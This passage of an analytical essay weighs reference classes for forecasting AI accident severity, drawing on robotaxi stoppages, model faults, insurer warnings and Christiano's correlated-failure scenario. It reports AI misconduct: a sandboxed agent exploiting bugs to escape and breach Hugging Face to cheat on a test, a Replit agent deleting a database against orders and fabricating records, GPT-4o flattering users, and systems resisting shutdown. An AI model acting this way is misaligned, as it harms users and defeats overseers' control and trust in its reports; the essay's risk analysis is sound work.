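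A complete outage is much easier to notice than a drop in answer quality. On December 14, 2025, another routing error at Anthropic stopped requests from reaching its servers. The company reversed the error, and service recovered within 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). The August routing error, which only made some answers worse, lasted more than 500 times as long.

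In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet during security tests, and the models gained access to real outside systems. Unlike a system in an outage, the models kept acting for hours, so the harm could keep growing.

### Faults in the model and faults around it

| | Wuhan | San Francisco | GPT-4o | Claude, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
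| Shared cause | Probably a lost connection to servers | A confirmation rule and too few remote workers | A change in training | Three errors in servers and a compiler |
| Number affected | At least 100 cars | Almost 1,600 stoppages | At most about 500 million weekly users | Up to 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour |
| Duration | Up to two hours for passengers | Until Waymo suspended service that evening | About 5 days | About a month |
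| Known harm | At least 3 road accidents | An ambulance and fire crews delayed | Not measured | Worse answers, not measured |
| What ended it | Staff and police cleared the roads | Cars pulled over and returned to depots | Return to the earlier version | Correction of each error |
| Location of the fault | Probably around the model | Around the model | In the model | Around the model |

One way to locate a fault is to ask whether the problem would disappear if everything except the model's weights were corrected. If it would, the fault was in the surrounding software. This was the case with Claude in 2025, when correcting the servers restored its answers. GPT-4o's flattery came from its weights, so correcting OpenAI's servers would not have reduced it.

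Only faults in the learned model are a new kind of failure. The Next Web quotes Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy, as saying the Wuhan stoppage showed that driverless cars could "still go wrong in completely new ways". A hundred empty cars blocking a city's roads is new, but computers have been losing their connections for decades, and engineers know how to look for the cause.

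A learned fault is harder to find and repair than a coding error. OpenAI could not fix the flattery by correcting a line of code, so it went back to an older model. Its tests could have caught the problem only if someone had thought to look for it. The model flattered users even though OpenAI's published rules for its models already had a section against flattery, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted in Fortune (2025). A learned fault can also turn up in competitors' models, because models from different companies tend to share errors.

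A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator has challenged the diagnosis of GPT-4o's flattery. According to Fortune, Pliny compared the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain the flattery. If they do, part of the fault was outside the model. But OpenAI says it changed the prompt on Sunday as a stopgap, and Pliny may have found only that change.

Some faults are hard to assign to either the model or the software around it. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made its work worse. Customers who used the same models without the tool did not have this problem, so the weights were sound. One of the changes was an instruction to keep messages short, including a limit of 25 words between certain steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of testing had shown no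 problem, but that a broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop on one measure. The instruction was ordinary English with no error in it. Removing it fixed the problem, so the fault was outside the model, but nobody could have predicted the effect without knowing how the model would respond.

### How little this says about severity

None of the four cases in the table has a recorded death or a measured total cost, so a forecaster cannot fit a tail to them. They also do not show that fleet failures are rarely fatal. By the formula for events that have not happened, four failures without a death are consistent with up to 53 percent of such failures being fatal. That limit holds only if the four are a fair sample, but they are known because stopped cars are easy to film and because two AI companies chose to explain what went wrong.

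The robotaxi stoppages give a little more evidence about the invented fleet of 100,000 driverless cars, in which 1 percent of the 40,000 moving cars had a fatal crash and 400 people died. Wuhan and San Francisco together had about 1,700 stoppages and no known fatal crash. If each stoppage was an independent test of the same risk, the chance of a fatal crash per stoppage is probably below 0.18 percent, which would mean at most about 70 deaths in the invented fleet.

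But most of the stoppages were in San Francisco, where many cars had halted at intersections in a traffic jam. Taken alone, the hundred cars in Wuhan, some of them on fast roads, are consistent with a chance of death of up to 3 percent per stopped car, or about 1,200 deaths. Neither incident shows what would happen if a fleet's cars lost their steering or kept driving on false information.

The harm from the GPT-4o update is even harder to put a limit on. If the update led one weekly user in a million into a serious mistake, such as stopping a necessary medicine, that would be 500 people around the world. Their doctors and families would have had little reason to connect the cases, and OpenAI withdrew the update after five days.

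## Whether software is a closer reference class for AI than industrial plants

There is no death toll or total cost for any AI fleet failure so far, so forecasters still have to rely on records of other kinds of accident. But every accident belongs to many classes. The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage was a software failure, a traffic incident, probably a communications outage, and an early breakdown of a new means of transport. A forecaster estimating the chance that the next stoppage kills ten people would get a different answer from the records of each class.

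Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it affects all the main theories of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency in past cases. In his view, the chance of a disaster has no single value, but it may have one given a condition, such as that the accident is a software accident. People making decisions still have to choose which condition to use.

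### What makes a class close

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The class of AI catastrophes is empty, and collections of smaller AI incidents rarely include loss figures. A forecaster therefore has to use a wider class, but Reichenbach's rule gives no guidance on whether to widen it towards software or towards nuclear power.

Statistics can sometimes settle the choice. A University of Kent blog post describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to compare reference classes the way statisticians compare models, mainly with Akaike's information criterion:

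$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here k is the number of quantities a model has to estimate, L is how probable the model makes the observed data, and a lower score is better. Splitting a class into narrower ones adds to k, so it lowers the score only if the fit improves enough to outweigh the increase. But the method needs observed outcomes, and there have been no AI catastrophes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer pricing thousands of small chatbot errors could use such tools, but they are little help in forecasting one disaster.

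The remaining option is to choose a reference class by cause. *The propensity theory* (2007) answers the reference class problem with Judea Pearl's account of causality, which starts from a model of what causes what. For accidents, this means two classes are close if the same things determine how bad their accidents get. Data centers and aluminum smelters both use enormous amounts of electricity, but electricity use doesn't affect how far a bad model update spreads, so the smelters' accident record doesn't help predict AI accidents.

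| What affects severity | Ordinary software | Industrial plants | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact copies | Similar designs, built one by one | Exact copies of a model |
| Updates | Remote, often within minutes | Slow work at each site | Remote, often within minutes |
| Suppliers | Often a few for everyone | Partly shared | A few for most users |
| Typical design error | A bad requirement, correctly carried out | A bad design, plus wear and operator error | A learned tendency that nobody asked for |
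| Location | Anywhere | One site with a limited number of neighbors | Anywhere |
| Physical hazard | Only what the software controls | Stored on site | Only what the AI controls |
| Approval before use | Rare outside fields such as aviation | Licenses and inspections | Rare in most uses |
| After a failure | Stops, or repeats the error | Heat, pressure and poison keep acting | May look for another way to finish its task |

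AI looks much more like software in most of these rows, but counting rows is a poor way to choose a reference class because they affect different parts of the harm. Copying, updates and suppliers determine how many units a fault reaches, while physical hazard determines how much damage each unit does. Industrial plants provide better evidence about physical hazard. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, far more than any known software accident.

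It is harder to say whether AI is regulated more like software or more like industrial plants. An AI system that helped run a reactor would come under the nuclear regulator, so the plant's safety rules would apply to it, as would the plant's hazards. Most AI systems need no license, and the plants in the accident record were supervised much more strictly than those systems are.

### Copies that do different jobs

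The argument for software starts from the premise that developers deploy AI as many copies of one model or of closely related models. In support, Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. If the three had equal shares, a fault shared by all of one provider's models would affect about 27 percent of deployments. A fault in only one model would affect fewer, because each provider sells several.

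The main objection is that copies of the same model may have little else in common, as when one company uses the model to write newsletters and another uses it to approve payments. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum note in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but cannot easily show what for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends looking at these factors outside the model, which it groups into the deployment context, the system's "affordances" (its opportunities to affect the world) and its permissions.

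The same is true of ordinary software. CrowdStrike's sensor ran on hospital computers and on office machines that nobody urgently needed, and the faulty file crashed both. The premise therefore still holds, but the number of copies can overstate how severe a failure would be. If a million copies of a model are in use and only one in 1,000 can move money or control machinery, only those 1,000 copies may matter for a catastrophe.

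### Why insurers fear correlated failures

The argument also requires copies to fail together, a premise that insurers in particular have taken seriously. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools" and would struggle to price job losses, market turmoil and lawsuits that all came from AI at once (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He later applied the same point to a mistake by an AI provider, saying the market could absorb one loss of $400 million but not thousands of them. A thousand such losses would total $400 billion, well over twice the cost of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

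The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re agrees, arguing that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. In passages quoted in The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, the broker attributes this risk to the small number of companies that provide foundation models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, a think tank that does not sell insurance, compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic rather than to ordinary liability claims.

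Trout and colleagues add a scenario in which an AI disaster does about $100 billion in direct damage. They think it could then cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, mostly because insurers would withdraw cover, companies would stop adopting AI and investors would flee. The CrowdStrike outage caused no such retreat from security software, so this part of the scenario rests instead on the collapse of terrorism insurance after 2001 and the public turn against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Plants may well be the closer class for how people react to an accident. China's nationwide halt to new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage was a small example of such a reaction.

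Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, stresses that the $100 billion is a scenario, not a forecast, and reports that some people in the industry think the warnings may be overstated. The company behind the scenario, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if businesses want special cover. Aon and Gallagher Re arrange insurance for a fee, and CyberCube sells models of the risk. The warnings are also not independent of one another, because Kalinich co-wrote the report containing the scenario.

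Insurers have also acted on the fear. According to CSIS, more than 60 filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. This is only slightly better evidence than a warning in a brochure, because insurers give up very little income by excluding AI, which most existing policies cover by default at no extra charge.

An insurer's worst case can also differ from everyone else's. Ten thousand claims of $1 million each, all in one week, could ruin a small insurer that had counted on a few hundred a year, even if nobody died. The claims would total $10 billion, no more than the higher estimates of what the CrowdStrike outage cost.

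### How much of an AI fleet would fail at once

The best evidence that AI users can fail at the same time comes from outages at their suppliers. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* mentions a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, with estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. However, this was a loss of service rather than a model making the same bad decision everywhere.

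The record is less alarming for bad decisions. CrowdStrike is the only one of the five famous cases in which many separate machines failed at once, and most learned faults would cause harm one request at a time. Baiju Devani of the AI insurer Armilla, however, considers it a matter of when, not whether, AI causes a large event, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Devani may be right, but one would expect a seller of AI insurance to hold that view.

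A better reply on behalf of the premise concerns safeguards. Companies often protect an AI system with several layers, such as a filter, a second model that checks the first, and a human reviewer. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well this works depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. If all the layers miss the same dangerous actions, the extra ones don't help, just as Ariane 5's backup guidance unit didn't. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it checks could easily share the agent's blind spots, whereas a reactor's concrete containment does not share the reactor's design errors.

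### Christiano's scenario and the sceptics' reply

The weakest of the four premises is that AI accidents have a heavier severity tail than plant accidents because AI systems fail together. A shared fault does not always make the tail heavier, and the tail for nuclear accidents is already extreme. The argument is incomplete without some reason to expect losses far beyond any in the software record.

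*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a society that gradually hands its work to automated systems. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence because influence helped them score well in training. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then pushes a few systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and they start to fail. Their failures change the conditions for other systems, which fail in turn. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, and at some point society becomes unable to recover from one.

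A sceptic can answer that people have recovered quickly from every fleet-wide failure so far. The CrowdStrike outage and the A320 recall were both largely over within a week, and neither has a recorded death. People always knew how to undo the damage and had working equipment to do it.

Christiano argues that this would stop being true. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he imagined a world that had delegated its work to something like 100 billion automated workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the automated workers could prevent anyone from switching them off.

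Dependence on AI systems and their resistance to being switched off are separate obstacles to recovery, and dependence alone is probably the smaller one. As in the example of an airline's backlog, losing the ability to work by hand slows recovery but need not prevent it. Recovery could become impossible if the repair required the systems that had failed, for example if a power grid needed AI to restart and the AI needed power from that grid. Engineers can look for such loops in advance and remove them. Planning for systems that resist being switched off would be much harder, and past outages provide no evidence about such resistance.

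Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment under Christiano's essay that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He added that society could not easily survive every world leader launching a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination.

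The essay describes what failure would probably look like if it happened, but in the same discussion Christiano wrote that the median outcome was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The scenario provides a mechanism for extreme tail outcomes, but no estimate of how often it would operate.

Software's death toll is low partly because engineers kept it out of some dangerous systems, which weakens the sceptics' point about deaths. In Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson explains that engineers prevented accidental detonation of nuclear bombs with simple mechanical systems and deliberately avoided software. If companies and armies put AI in such systems, more people could die even if AI is as reliable as ordinary software. Software's record will be a better guide to deaths from AI if they keep AI out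 of those systems too.

### Where the software record stops applying

The final premise is that forecasts of AI accident severity should rely on the software record. Insurers already do this for ordinary losses. Kalinich told the Senate that many AI risks resemble existing ones, such as cyber risk, so insurers can use loss data from those risks. Kalinich also listed exceptions for which there is too little data, including invented answers, faults in autonomous robots and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

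Laux and colleagues think the cyber framework still largely fits when an AI provider goes down or sends out a flawed version, but not when AI acts like an employee or an outside party, making decisions that only people used to make. They compare AI and cyber risk to airplanes and cars. Both are transport, but an insurer who treated them as one class would have missed what mattered most about each.

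Their clearest example is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI was testing a new model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment with no internet access. An agent running the model tried to cheat on a test problem. It used previously unknown software bugs to reach other OpenAI computers, including one with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal information that would help it cheat.

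Neither a program with an ordinary bug nor a leaking pipe behaves like this. Suppose a barrier has a weak point at one place in 10,000. A leak that presses on one random place gets through with a chance of 0.01 percent. A system that tries 10,000 random places gets through with a chance of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A system that learns from each attempt to get past a barrier would succeed more often than one that doesn't. Barriers that worked well in industrial plants and ordinary software may therefore work much worse against an AI system that has a reason to get past them.

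An AI system may also hide what it has done. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. The harm from a software fault depends on how long people take to notice it, and all the estimates of that time in the software record come from faults that no system was hiding.

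Misuse is another problem for both reference classes, because a chemical plant accident happens wherever equipment fails, while an attacker using AI can choose the plant closest to a city. AI agents also receive far more open-ended requests than most programs do, so they encounter more situations that weren't tested. Ariane 5 also failed in an untested situation, but its planned trajectory was available before launch, so engineers could have tested the software against it.

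A defender of the software class can accept this objection and still use the class for the failures it covers. Most AI failures so far have been outages, bad updates and wrong settings, which closely resemble ordinary software failures. The objection is a good reason to use other reference classes as well.

The record will also age quickly. Trout and colleagues put the cycle from developing a system to learning from its use at about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. So developers can fix faults sooner, but accident data from three years ago may describe models that nobody uses any more.

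### Using several classes at once

A forecaster can use different reference classes for different parts of the question. Software failures can help estimate how many units a fault reaches, and plant and transport accidents can help estimate the harm per unit. The relevant accidents would be those of airliners for AI that flies aircraft and those of chemical works for AI that controls valves. Goal-directed behavior and misuse need a separate estimate.

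Suppose one AI model controls 500 chemical plants and has a serious fault. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the fault leads to a single accident killing at least 1,000 people. All the numbers below are invented.

The forecaster estimates from the plant record that each plant the fault disrupts has a 0.01 percent chance of such an accident. If the fault affects only one plant, as a cracked pipe would, the overall chance, L (for local), is also 0.01 percent.

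If the fault spreads like a software fault, it may reach many plants. The earlier example of a staged rollout had 80 percent of bad changes reaching 1 percent of units, 16 percent reaching 10 percent, and 4 percent reaching all of them. For 500 plants this means 5, 50 or 500 plants, and the chance is

$$S \approx 0.8 \times 0.05\% + 0.16 \times 0.50\% + 0.04 \times 4.9\% \approx 0.31\%$$

The forecaster then gives a weight w to software-like spread, and a probability g that the trouble is deliberate or goal-directed. In that case the chance of 1,000 deaths is G, which the forecaster guesses is 10 percent. The combined estimate is

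$$P = (1-g)\,\big[\,wS + (1-w)L\,\big] + gG$$

| Weight on software-like spread (w) | Chance of goal-directed trouble (g) | Chance of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.16% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.31% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.1% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Much of that range comes from the first row, where the forecaster is certain that the fault will stay at one plant. Among less extreme views, the choice between software and plants matters less than one might expect. With g at zero, raising w from 25 to 75 percent less than triples the estimate. With w at 50 percent, raising g from 1 to 10 percent more than quadruples it. When g is 10 percent, about seven-eighths of the estimate comes from the guess about G. If G were 1 percent rather than 10 percent, the estimate in the last row would fall from 1.1 percent to 0.25 percent.

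Using software for both spread and harm would have hidden the danger, because no known software accident has killed 1,000 people. Plant data alone would have given 0.01 percent. Taking spread from software and harm from plants is better than either, but it assumes that the two are unrelated. Regulators would probably require slower updates for chemical plants than for office computers, which would make S too high. But emergencies at 50 plants in one night would strain fire crews and hospitals, so each accident could kill more people than in past plant accidents.

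Accident records don't give values for g or G. A forecaster could start with the factors in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, asking what the model can reach from inside a plant and what it has permission to do there. If the model can only recommend valve settings and an operator has to make each change, g might be far below 1 percent. If the model can open the valves itself and also switch off the alarms, the forecaster should raise both g and G, but the size of the increase would still be a guess.
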